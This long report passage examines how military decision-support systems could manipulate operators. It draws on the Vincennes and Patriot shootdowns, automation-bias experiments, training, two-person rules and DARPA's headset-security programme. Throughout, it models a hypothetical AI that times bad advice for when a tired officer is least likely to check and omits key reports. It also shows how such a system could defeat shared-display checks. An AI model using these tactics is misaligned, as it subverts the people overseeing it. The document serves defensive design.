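The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because it arrived only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and the captain already knew that an unidentified aircraft was approaching and ignoring warnings. Crowe also doubted that the F-14 label had made a difference. He argued that without it the aircraft would have kept its earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way.

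If Crist was right, a manipulator could have changed the outcome with one false detail that matched what the crew already feared. If Crowe was right, the default label and the short time had already largely decided the outcome, and a manipulator would have gained more by influencing the defaults than by altering a late report. Crist himself ordered a correction to the standing guidance, which labelled every aircraft taking off from Iran as an assumed enemy. Either way, the main screens omitted a decisive number without displaying anything false, much like the list on the watch officer's screen. Crowe recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

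### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot, a ground-based missile system, was used to shoot down ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. It also destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had classified one jet as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

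The board found three main shortfalls:

- The IFF equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises.
- Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
- The system's software, displays and operating rules did not suit the conditions. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

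That trust was not a lapse by individual operators. A largely automatic system makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the two shootdowns were its only mistaken engagements, Patriot wrongly attacked only about one flight in 20,000, but two of the 11 targets it engaged, or 18%, were friendly. The overload detector described earlier had the same problem with rare events.

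The board recommended giving operators more control. Its unclassified summary does not address how many people should staff a battery or how experienced they should be, although more control helps only if operators can use it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had deteriorated because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. An officer who had lost those skills would have had little basis for overruling the software.

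People also had different roles in the two cases. On the Vincennes, the missiles would not launch until the captain acted. The more automatic a Patriot battery is, the more its operator's job becomes deciding whether to stop a launch, so a manipulator would only need to make the operator hesitate.

### Measuring how people respond to a machine's advice

Neither inquiry could measure how common over-reliance is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more, in each of which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft and answer. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether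 the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, so it should have contradicted a participant's first answer about half the time. If participants rarely changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

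The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from an AI, at different levels of background in AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people over-rely on it, while greater knowledge corrects this. The pattern fits, but the measure is weak because it combines responses to right and wrong advice, and changing an answer is an error only when the advice is wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so there is little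 evidence for the right-hand end of that row.

Their statistical models explained at most about 2% of the variation in who switched and when. A manipulator who knew an officer's age, education and attitude to AI would still have had little idea whether that officer would accept a particular recommendation.

Two newer experiments used people in uniform. *What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning closer to what its advice deserved. The researchers credit military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Timing may also explain the difference, because the public had taken part by mid-2023 and everybody gained more experience with AI over the next two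 years. Cadets are also not yet officers, and these took a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit.

The larger experiment suggests that military personnel distrust AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's reasoning reduced the aversion.

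These results count against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. They are less reassuring about manipulation. If explanations make officers more willing to accept advice, a compromised system can supply explanations, and people in Li and Yin's experiment rated altered explanations about as trustworthy as genuine ones. Neither military experiment tested whether people who are wary of an AI's recommendations are also wary of the order in which it lists reports.

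### TADMUS

The US Navy's main research response was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme that ran through the 1990s. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) traces the programme to the Vincennes shootdown and to an Iraqi aircraft's mistaken attack on the USS Stark in 1987. TADMUS researchers developed training for combat teams and, separately, a new display for their commanders, then tested the two together in a final experiment.

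The display put the most important facts about an aircraft in one place, along with the evidence for treating it as friendly, neutral or hostile. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe the training that went with it:

1. **Decision skills (two and a half hours):** Officers worked through seven computer lessons built around ambiguous situations in a combat information centre, with tests along the way.
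2. **Teamwork (half an hour):** A video and an instructor taught them to recognise good and bad examples of passing information, communicating, supporting one another and taking the lead.
3. **Practice and review (two and a half hours):** The team fought a simulated air battle, then replayed it on the new display and paused at the difficult moments. An instructor led the first review. After a second battle, the officer playing the captain led the review, and the team had to identify its own mistakes.

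Teaching all the methods TADMUS had developed would have taken about 12 and a half hours, so the researchers chose the parts they considered most important. They left out stress management, so the experiment included demanding scenarios but no separate instruction in handling stress.

*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports on 96 Navy officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received the training, and each team's two commanders also used the display. The other eight teams had neither. Each team then played four half-hour scenarios set in the Gulf.

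A rater scored each team's teamwork from recordings without knowing which teams had received the training. With eight teams in each group, the published test results correspond to a Cohen's d of about 2.0 for exchanging information, 1.6 for communication, 1.3 for leadership and 0.9 for supporting one another. The last difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These effects are very large, but the training had taught the same kinds of behaviour that the rater scored. Exchanging information better would probably have helped on the Vincennes, where an officer's suggestion that the aircraft might be a commercial flight had no effect.

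The effect on decisions is harder to interpret. Johnston and colleagues combined each team's performance with each member's reported workload:

efficiency = (performance − workload) ÷ √2

Both are standardised, so an average member of an average team scores 0. The commanders scored 0.20 with the training and display and −0.32 without them. Their teammates, who did not have the display, scored −0.05 with training and 0.08 without it. Everyone in a team received the same performance score, so the difference between commanders and teammates can only come from workload. This suggests the display made the commanders' job feel easier, but it isn't evidence that they made better decisions.

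The trained teams' advantage also appeared mainly in actions that were correct but late. Both groups' efficiency was close to zero for actions taken on time. For late actions, the trained teams scored 0.14 and the others −0.18, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the trained teams worked more deliberately. That would help an officer deciding whether to fire, but the watch officer had only ten minutes to halt a strike, and a correct decision after that would have been too late to save the trucks.

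The researchers also did not assign teams to the two conditions at random. Every trained team had the display as well, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the display.

### Practice under stress and with faulty automation

Stress-exposure training covers what the final TADMUS experiment left out. Instructors first explain how stress affects people, then teach ways of coping, and finally have trainees practise while noise, time pressure or danger increases. *Team Exposure Stress Training (TEST)* (Samman and Milham, 2005) proposes a version for whole teams. Its example is a search party in Afghanistan that finds unexploded ordnance in a building and comes under sniper fire.

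The broadest evidence comes from a closely related method, stress inoculation training. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. Training correlated at 0.51 with lower performance anxiety, 0.37 with lower general anxiety at the time, and 0.30 with better performance under stress. The last figure corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.6, meaning the average trained person would do better than roughly 73% of untrained people.

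The training therefore calmed people more than it improved their performance. A calmer watch officer might read further down the list, or she might feel less uneasy about accepting the suggestion to reassess in fifteen minutes. Training of this kind should help most with mistakes that come from panic or overload, but it would not make up for the sleep she had missed.

Training with automation that sometimes fails is meant to reduce over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Trainees who never see a system fail therefore learn to stop checking it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the remedy in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, a small experiment with 24 participants and a simulated industrial process. Participants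 who saw occasional wrong diagnoses during training later checked the system's advice more thoroughly than those who had not, though still not thoroughly enough. The remedy would take little extra work, because an instructor could plant a few wrong recommendations in an exercise that a headquarters already planned to run.

### Learning to recognise manipulation

A third kind of training shows trainees weakened examples of manipulation tactics, such as false urgency, invented evidence or emotional pressure, so that they will recognise real attempts.

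The effect can fade within weeks. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) tested a game in which players learn misinformation techniques by using them. People who played it rated misleading headlines as less reliable than people who played Tetris did. The effect lasted at least three months when players were retested regularly, but without retests it was no longer significant after two months. The retests seem to have acted as refreshers, and a military unit could easily arrange them.

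Judging a decision-support system is very different from judging headlines, because a headline can contain a recognisable trick, while every line on the watch officer's screen was true. A trained person would have more to notice in the tactics that chatbots used in Sabour and colleagues' trial, though even there most of the replies used ordinary sales techniques. Training could still teach officers to ask what a screen has left out or moved down, and on the Vincennes, asking for the altitude reading would have been enough.

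### A system that adapts to the trainee

Stress training and practice with faulty automation both assume that the machine's errors do not depend on the person using it. An instructor who plants wrong recommendations at random teaches an officer roughly how often to check. A manipulative system could learn when she checks and interfere at other times.

Suppose training leads an officer to verify one recommendation in five. If ten bad recommendations arrive at random times, there is an 89% chance that she catches at least one. But suppose the system has learned from its logs that she verifies only one in fifty near the end of a night shift. If all ten arrive then, the chance falls to 18%. Her training has not failed in the ordinary sense, since she still verifies one in five overall.

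None of the training experiments described here included such an opponent. A useful trial would train half of a group of officers and then give everyone the same number of bad recommendations. Some officers would get them at random times, and the others at times chosen by a model of each officer's checking habits. If training helped much less when the model chose the timing, that would show that exercises with random faults overstate the protection that training gives. Researchers could run this trial with existing methods, because "Learning to Lie" already used an attacker that timed its wrong answers.

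Training could also make officers harder to predict. If a random draw decides which recommendations an officer must verify, the system can no longer use her past habits to predict which one she will check next. The draw would have to take place outside the system, and she would need to verify against a source the system does not control, which would have to come from independent checks rather than training.

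### The cost of too much distrust

Training officers to be suspicious of a system can also make them reject sound advice, and most advice from a good system is sound. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which five are wrong, and an untrained officer rejects one of the five. After training she rejects four, which prevents three errors. But if the training also makes her reject three more of the 95 sound recommendations, or about 3%, she makes three new errors, which cancel the benefit.

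That calculation treats every error as equally serious. If following bad advice were ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the course would remain worthwhile until she rejected nearly 32% more of the sound recommendations. A headquarters should decide which mistakes it most wants to avoid before deciding how much distrust to teach. The answer may differ from one decision to the next, because reluctance to accept an AI's proposal for a strike may protect civilians, but reluctance to accept its warning that civilians are nearby could kill them.

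After the attack on the Stark, the US Navy told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fourteen months later, the captain of the Vincennes had to weigh his responsibility to defend his ship against the chance that the aircraft was harmless. The inquiry does not blame the revised rules, but they show how correcting for one kind of error can make the opposite kind more likely.

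Distrust doesn't always protect an officer from a manipulator. An officer who always rejects a system's advice in certain situations is as predictable as one who always accepts it, and a system with a model of her could exploit this by recommending the opposite of its goal. Training should tie her response to evidence she can check, such as the altitude reading on the Vincennes, instead of just raising or lowering her trust in machines.

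## The two-person rule and independent checks

A well-trained officer can still miss something late in a shift, so a headquarters might require a second person to agree. The two-person rule in nuclear weapons work is the most developed version of this safeguard. It is mainly meant to stop a rogue or careless individual, but a manipulative system could mislead both people through the same display.

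### How the rule works

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aims to prevent any lone individual from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, weapon system or critical component. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Giving one person an opportunity to tamper is a violation, even if that person touches nothing.

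Both members of a two-person team must hold a certificate of personal reliability and have completed safety training. Each must also know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Other provisions make it less likely that both will fail together. Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team, and guards who control entry to a zone cannot team up with anyone inside it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars people with access to "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways of defeating a weapon's safeguards, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

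Launching a Minuteman missile takes more than two people. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button* that both officers in a launch centre must turn their key and switches simultaneously to send one "launch vote", and a launch requires votes from two crews. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Launching Missiles* explains that the keys are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both. It adds that an airborne command post can agree to the launch in place of a second launch centre.

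The crews verify that an order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. Only the President has authority to use US nuclear weapons, so no two-person rule applies to the decision to launch. If a president ordered a launch because of a misleading summary, the codes would be valid and four honest officers would confirm them.

The rule works best against wrong actions that a colleague can see, such as a hand moving to the wrong switch, and is weaker against wrong beliefs. If the watch officer had asked a colleague to read her screen, he would also have seen the report about the trucks listed fourth, under the same dull heading. He might not qualify as a check by the Air Force's standard, because he could not promptly detect what was wrong.

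### Two officers and one display

Suppose a system can mislead any one officer with probability 0.2. If two officers judge independently, the probability that it misleads both is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The second officer has removed four-fifths of the risk. But this benefit shrinks if there can be a common-cause failure, in which two safeguards fail together because both depend on the same thing. Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor approximation, where p is the risk for one person and β is the share of it that comes from a common cause:

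probability of misleading both = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If half of each officer's risk comes from the AI display they share, the result is:

0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.11

This risk of 0.11 is almost three times the risk with independent officers. The display accounts for 0.10 of it, and adding officers does not reduce that part. A third officer at the same display would lower the total only to 0.101, whereas giving the second officer a fully separate source would lower it to 0.04.

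In machinery, common causes typically account for about a tenth of failures, which would give 0.05 in this example. The share for officers who use a decision-support system is unknown, but it could be well above half if the system supplies nearly everything they know about a target. Officers on the same roster may also be tired at the same time, or equally reluctant to wake the same commander.

They may not realise they share a source. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and conventional weapon systems could shape nuclear decisions without the decision-makers' knowledge. He recommends that leaders require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. The same problem could arise in an ordinary headquarters, where an officer who phones an analyst for a second opinion may hear a summary written by the same software.

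### Release decisions and stop decisions

A manipulator who wants to prevent an action has a different task. If both officers must agree to act, stalling either of them is enough. With independent officers and the same probability of 0.2, the chance of success is:

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

If either officer may act alone, the manipulator has to stall both, and the chance falls to 0.04. The table compares the two rules. The figures in brackets assume that half of each officer's risk comes from a common cause.

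| The manipulator's aim | Both officers must agree | Either officer may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cause an improper action | 0.04 (0.11) | 0.36 (0.29) |
| Prevent a proper action | 0.36 (0.29) | 0.04 (0.11) |

A common cause lowers 0.36 to 0.29 because the manipulator more often succeeds with both officers at once and less often with just one.

It is therefore better to require joint consent for release and to let any one person order a stop. If the watch officer's headquarters had let the drone's crew or a military lawyer halt the strike, delaying her would not have been enough to keep it from being stopped. But the crew or the lawyer would have needed to learn about the trucks from a source other than her screen.

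Letting either of two officers halt a mission makes it easier to halt sound missions by mistake. If each officer would wrongly halt 5% of them, independently, this rule stops nearly 10%, while requiring both to agree stops only 0.25%. An attacker who wanted missions to fail would also need to mislead only one officer. The extra halts are worth accepting if the force can fly the mission again an hour later, but they could be disastrous for a missile battery that has seconds to defend a city.

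The Minuteman system also limits a single crew's power to refuse. Wiese reports that several launch centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. A headquarters could adopt a milder version, in which one person can pause a strike but two people must agree to resume it. A manipulator who wanted the strike to continue would then have to mislead both people. Ideally, one of them would use a source that the manipulator did not control.

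### Experiments with two-person crews

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students performed simplified flying tasks. They tracked a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response. The students knew the aid could make mistakes, while the gauges and map were always right.

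In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, some with the aid and some without it. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

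The next experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the crew findings in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

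Skitka does not report separate averages for pairs and individuals, so pairs may have had a small advantage. With groups of this size, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of half a missed event. But if the members of each pair had failed independently, pairs would have missed fewer than half as many events as individuals, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected that. The second person therefore helped much less than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

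The experiment does not establish why, though the co-pilots were busy, both members of a pair saw the same screen, and a co-pilot who noticed something still had to speak up. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid made no measurable difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the typical errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed, from 3.84 under ordinary training to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed.

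Professional pilots made similar errors in a related NASA simulation with two-person crews. The simulation included no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped. In another experiment, by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers' attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, and they found the link only in a later analysis. The link may exist because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

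The aid in these experiments was faulty, not hostile, so it did not save its errors for moments when the co-pilot was busy.

### When more checkers check less

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at US nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks could make them less secure. He gave three reasons. An extra guard might be working with the attackers, which would create a new common cause of failure. Each guard may make less effort because they expect the others to notice trouble. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

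Laboratory evidence supports the point about effort. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes of light. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examined the numbers behind this argument. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, compared with 94% if both had kept up their effort. A third guard adds nothing, and with six guards the total falls to zero. Bunn found it more plausible that each added guard would multiply every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. In that version, total effectiveness rises above 90% and later declines, but never collapses.

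Bunn pointed out that nobody had public data on how strong the effect is. He suggested measuring it in exercises with mock attackers, although guards who know they are in a test may work harder than usual. A second guard helps in both versions of the model, so the argument against adding a sixth checker is stronger than the argument against adding a second.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security force using Sagan's three ideas. Common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive, and reduced effort made this worse. Taking more risks did not cause the problem by itself but left the system more exposed to it. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent but does not show that real guards behave this way.

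Reduced effort would be particularly harmful for officers who share a display. Suppose that having a colleague makes each officer less careful, so the chance of misleading each one rises from 0.2 to 0.34. If half of that risk comes from a common cause, the chance of misleading both is 0.2, and the pair is no harder to mislead than one careful officer working alone.

Assigning different tasks might prevent some of this neglect. One officer could use the AI's list while the other followed the drone's video and radio traffic, with each accountable for a named source. In Skitka's first experiment, students made more errors if they believed that the aid relieved them of responsibility or made them more accurate (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). They reported these beliefs afterwards, so their answers may partly reflect how they had worked. Skitka's pairs shared all the monitoring, so it is unclear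 whether dividing it would have helped.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Armed forces can also change the order in which officers receive information and the rules for acting on it. A search found no experiment that measured how much the following procedures help against a manipulative adviser or how much time they add. The case for them rests on how they work and on related experiments.

An officer who writes down a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation gives the system less opportunity to frame the question. Two officers should do this separately, because the first to speak could influence the other.

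People who make their own judgment first can still be swayed by bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the quiz players in "Learning to Lie" all answered before they saw any advice, and it influenced them anyway. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so judging first may have reduced the influence without preventing it.

The procedure would at least leave a record of each officer's first and final answers. If a system repeatedly persuaded tired officers to abandon sound judgments, a reviewer could find the pattern by comparing the two. The main drawback is the time needed to read the original reports. The watch officer could not have read a whole night's messages in ten minutes, but she could have read the latest message from the unit near the depot before opening the ranked list.

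### A separate source that officers actually see

Another of Skitka's studies suggests how to present independent information. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. The computer told them to shut down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices, and for each one they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no average preference for the computer.

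Skitka concludes that people who follow a computer's wrong instructions have usually failed to check other sources, rather than checked them and trusted the computer more. This supports showing a second source beside the AI's recommendation, just as prominently, instead of leaving it in an attachment. But the students in the study knew exactly how reliable each source was and were not flying an aircraft, while an officer seldom knows this and may have several other tasks.

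The two sources should also fail in different ways. The National Park Service describes missile warning from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and from coastal radars, which detect missiles launched from submarines. A fault in a satellite's heat sensor would not also cause a false detection on radar. Two AI summaries of the same intercepted message don't provide this protection, even if the AI systems come from different companies.

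For the watch officer, a useful second source would be the drone's video or a radio call to the unit that reported the trucks. A two-minute call would leave her time to halt the strike, provided she made it before spending most of her ten minutes on the AI's list.

### Criteria and deadlines fixed in advance

A headquarters can decide during the day, with rested staff, what should happen at 3:40 a.m. For example, a standing order could cancel a strike after any report of civilians near the target, unless two officers confirm at least five minutes before impact that the drone's video shows the area is clear.

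The order changes what happens if nobody acts. A delay by the watch officer now cancels the strike instead of letting it continue, so a manipulator must obtain two active approvals. However, the headquarters will lose some sound missions because a video link fails or an officer answers too late.

The order has to take effect even if the AI never draws attention to the report. The rule offers little protection if the system can avoid it by describing civilian trucks as "vehicles." The original message should trigger the rule, and a clock outside the system should measure the deadline.

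Criteria written in advance can also contain mistakes, like the default "assumed hostile" label on the Vincennes. A preset deadline for firing should set the latest time for a decision, but not require anyone to shoot.

### Read-back

In a read-back, one person repeats a message aloud so that another can catch mistakes. In the museum's account, missile crews verify a launch message this way, with the commander calling out the codes and the deputy repeating them. Repeating a twenty-word message takes about eight seconds at a normal speaking pace, so the read-back is probably the quickest of these checks.

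Read-back is good at catching a misheard number but can't reveal what the message left out. The watch officer could have repeated "reassess in fifteen minutes" perfectly and still missed her chance to halt the strike. A better format would require her to add the time to impact and the effect of doing nothing: "Reassess in fifteen minutes, impact in ten, strike continues." Anyone who heard this would notice that the reassessment comes after impact.

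An officer should read the time from a clock rather than rely on memory. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions sometimes "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there. Two officers who confidently repeated such a memory to each other would only reinforce the error.

### Rest and rotation

Missile crews have to follow the two-person rule and still get some sleep. In the mid-1970s, according to Nuclear Companion, the Air Force shortened alert tours from 36 hours to 24 and had one crew member rest inside the launch centre. The changes cut the number of crew members by a third. A more recent US Department of Defense account describes officers taking turns to rest, with at least one always awake.

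When a message arrives, one officer may be on watch while the other sleeps, but launching a missile still requires both. This arrangement suits a release decision, because waiting for the second officer to wake is safer than letting one person launch. It would suit a stop decision only if the officer on watch could halt the action alone.

The SAFTE fatigue model predicts that at 3:40 a.m., a relief officer who had woken fully rested at 11 p.m. would be at about 85% effectiveness, compared with a little under 70% for the watch officer. This is a rough prediction rather than a measured benefit. Many people cannot sleep well in the evening, and an officer woken only moments earlier would be groggy.

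Each handover takes time and can lose information. A relief officer who has not seen the earlier reports may rely heavily on a summary, and if the AI writes it, a manipulator has a new chance to omit something. The outgoing officer should brief the replacement in person, using the original messages for any strike in progress. Handovers should also take place well before or after planned strikes, because a decision-support system with access to the roster could predict when the next handover was due.

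## Limiting what a system may learn about its operator

Restricting a system's access to data about its operators targets the first two steps of the manipulation threat, observing operators and estimating their state. For example, a decision-support system that could not read the duty roster would be less able to predict the next handover or tell which officer was in the eleventh hour of her shift. The main research programme on this subject concerns soldiers who wear mixed-reality headsets, which add virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real world.

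### Intrinsic Cognitive Security

DARPA launched Intrinsic Cognitive Security (ICS) in October 2023 to protect headset users from attacks on their minds and senses. Its programme manager, Matthew Wilding, wanted the protections in place before unprotected headsets became common, according to DARPA's *Can Math Secure Mixed Reality Systems from Attack* (2023). The programme relies on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a computer system has a certain property. Engineers already use them to rule out some security flaws in software. ICS adds models of how people perceive, pay attention and fall ill.

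The call for proposals, DARPA's *Intrinsic Cognitive Security (ICS)* (2023), divides the problems into five categories.

| Category | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology | Nausea, dizziness or headaches | Flooding the headset with information so that the picture lags |
| Perception | Misreading a situation | A virtual object that hides a real event |
| Attention | Distraction or confusion | Unimportant alarms at a key moment |
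| Confidence | Doubt about real or virtual information | Inconsistent data that leads a soldier to switch the headset off |
| Status | Misuse of data about the wearer | An adversary obtains the soldier's location or pupil width |

A status attack may do no harm alone, but an attacker can use it to decide when to try a different attack. Virginia Tech, whose researchers work on status and attention for the programme, describes an adversary who has real-time access to an operator's data and wants to know whether the operator is in a vulnerable state. Brendan David-John, one of those researchers, points out that eye tracking can reveal when someone is distracted or about to select an object.

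Some likely headset users direct air strikes. Höllerer (2025), in *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security*, gives the example of forward observers and air controllers who mark targets through a headset. An enemy could fly a swarm of drones into view just to give them more to monitor, and would gain most if they were already overloaded.

### What a mathematical guarantee means

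DARPA's example of a status guarantee would keep pupil width from being "unnecessarily shared". To prove it, researchers need a model of the headset's information flow, covering the components that handle the reading and the channels through which data leaves. In the strictest version, nothing sent outside may depend on the reading:

output(p, s) = output(q, s), for all p, q and s

Here p and q are any two pupil widths, and s is all the system's other input. If only the pupil width changes, an outsider must receive exactly the same messages. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

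A proof that a headset keeps its wearer's pupil width private must show more than that no message contains the measurement. Suppose the headset sends map updates immediately when the wearer's pupils are narrow and delays them when they are wide. The timing reveals whether the pupils are narrow or wide, so the proof would fail if the formal model of the headset included timing. Ordinary testing could miss a delay that occurred only under rare conditions, whereas a proof covers every combination of conditions in the model.

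The strict version would also forbid some useful messages, such as a headset's warning to a medic that a soldier is exhausted, because the warning depends on the measurement. DARPA's word "unnecessarily" leaves room for such a channel. Designers could then prove that no other channel carries the information, and limit how much this one carries. One yes-or-no message an hour, sent at fixed times, reveals at most 12 bits over a 12-hour shift, while an eye tracker that takes 60 readings a second produces about 2.6 million readings. But a manipulator may need only the one bit that shows whether the soldier is tired, so who receives the warning matters more than how short it is.

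A status guarantee can be absolute within its model, because it concerns only where data goes. Guarantees in the other categories are harder to make absolute, because they depend on how people react. Engineers might prove that a headset's picture never lags beyond some limit, but only studies of people can show that the limit prevents nausea in most users. DARPA therefore accepts probabilistic guarantees.

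### What a proof leaves open

A proof that the system cannot learn pupil width protects that measurement, but other signals may still reveal the wearer's condition. In an invented example, the watch officer is tired 40% of the time on night shifts, and she answers alerts slowly in 60% of her tired moments and 30% of her rested ones. One slow answer raises the chance that she is tired to 57%, and three in a row raise it to 84% if each answer counts as independent evidence. The system can infer this without learning anything from her pupils, so the proof would still be correct.

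Designers could add response times to the list of protected data, but a decision-support system has to receive an officer's clicks to work, and it could time them. Designers may also overlook indirect ways that protected data can leak. Foveated rendering, for example, saves computing power by drawing full detail only where a headset's wearer is looking. According to *EyeSpy* (2026), this can expose the direction of gaze even to apps that have no access to the eye tracker. A proof would catch this leak only if its model included how the headset draws its picture.

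A proof about a headset's software can't prevent leaks that bypass the software, such as through video of the wearer. People tend to move their heads slightly when they shift their gaze. In *GAZEleak*, Heo and Lee (2026) used video of these movements, filmed from across a room, to infer six-digit passcodes that wearers had entered by looking at the digits. They call their evidence preliminary, and inferring a passcode is different from detecting fatigue.

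A command post also needs a boundary between a fatigue monitor and the software that ranks reports. ICS mostly considers an outside adversary, so a guarantee that data stays within the system is valuable. But in the watch officer's case the decision-support system is the manipulator, and it could use the data kept inside it to manipulate her. Designers would have to prove that the order of the list stays the same when her fatigue estimate changes and the reports do not.

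If information about an operator's fatigue never reaches a language model, directly or through other data, the model's output cannot depend on it. Proving that the information never reaches the model would not require anyone to understand how the model works internally. Engineers could concentrate on the much simpler software that controls which files and messages the model receives.

### Contracts, schedule and published results

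ICS was planned to last 36 months from July 2024, with the first 18 mainly for models and proofs and the last 18 mainly for prototypes. If the teams have kept to that schedule, the second phase began in January 2026 and will end in mid-2027. DARPA's *ICS* notes that the teams will use various commercial products instead of a single headset.

In June and July 2024, DARPA awarded $8.1 million to SRI International, $7.7 million to Systems and Technology Research and $4.9 million to Apogee Research, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers pick three for cyber security protection for mixed reality systems*. Pennsylvania State University and George Washington University lead another team, VeriPro, which has $9 million over three years, according to GW Engineering's *Enhancing the Security of Mixed Reality Technologies* (2024). These four awards total $29.7 million. Collins Aerospace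 leads another team, MATRICS.

DARPA measures progress by counting proved guarantees and validated models. In the second phase, it also measures how far prototypes can put the guarantees into practice. This is a reasonable way to manage research, but a high count would not show that attackers succeed less often.

Iowa State University's *MATRICS* lists nine papers and talks from 2025 and 2026. Their titles cover models of human thinking, vulnerabilities in headsets and whether anyone can prove that an operator won't get distracted. No title mentions pupils, gaze or the protection of users' data, though one of the broader papers could include a status guarantee.

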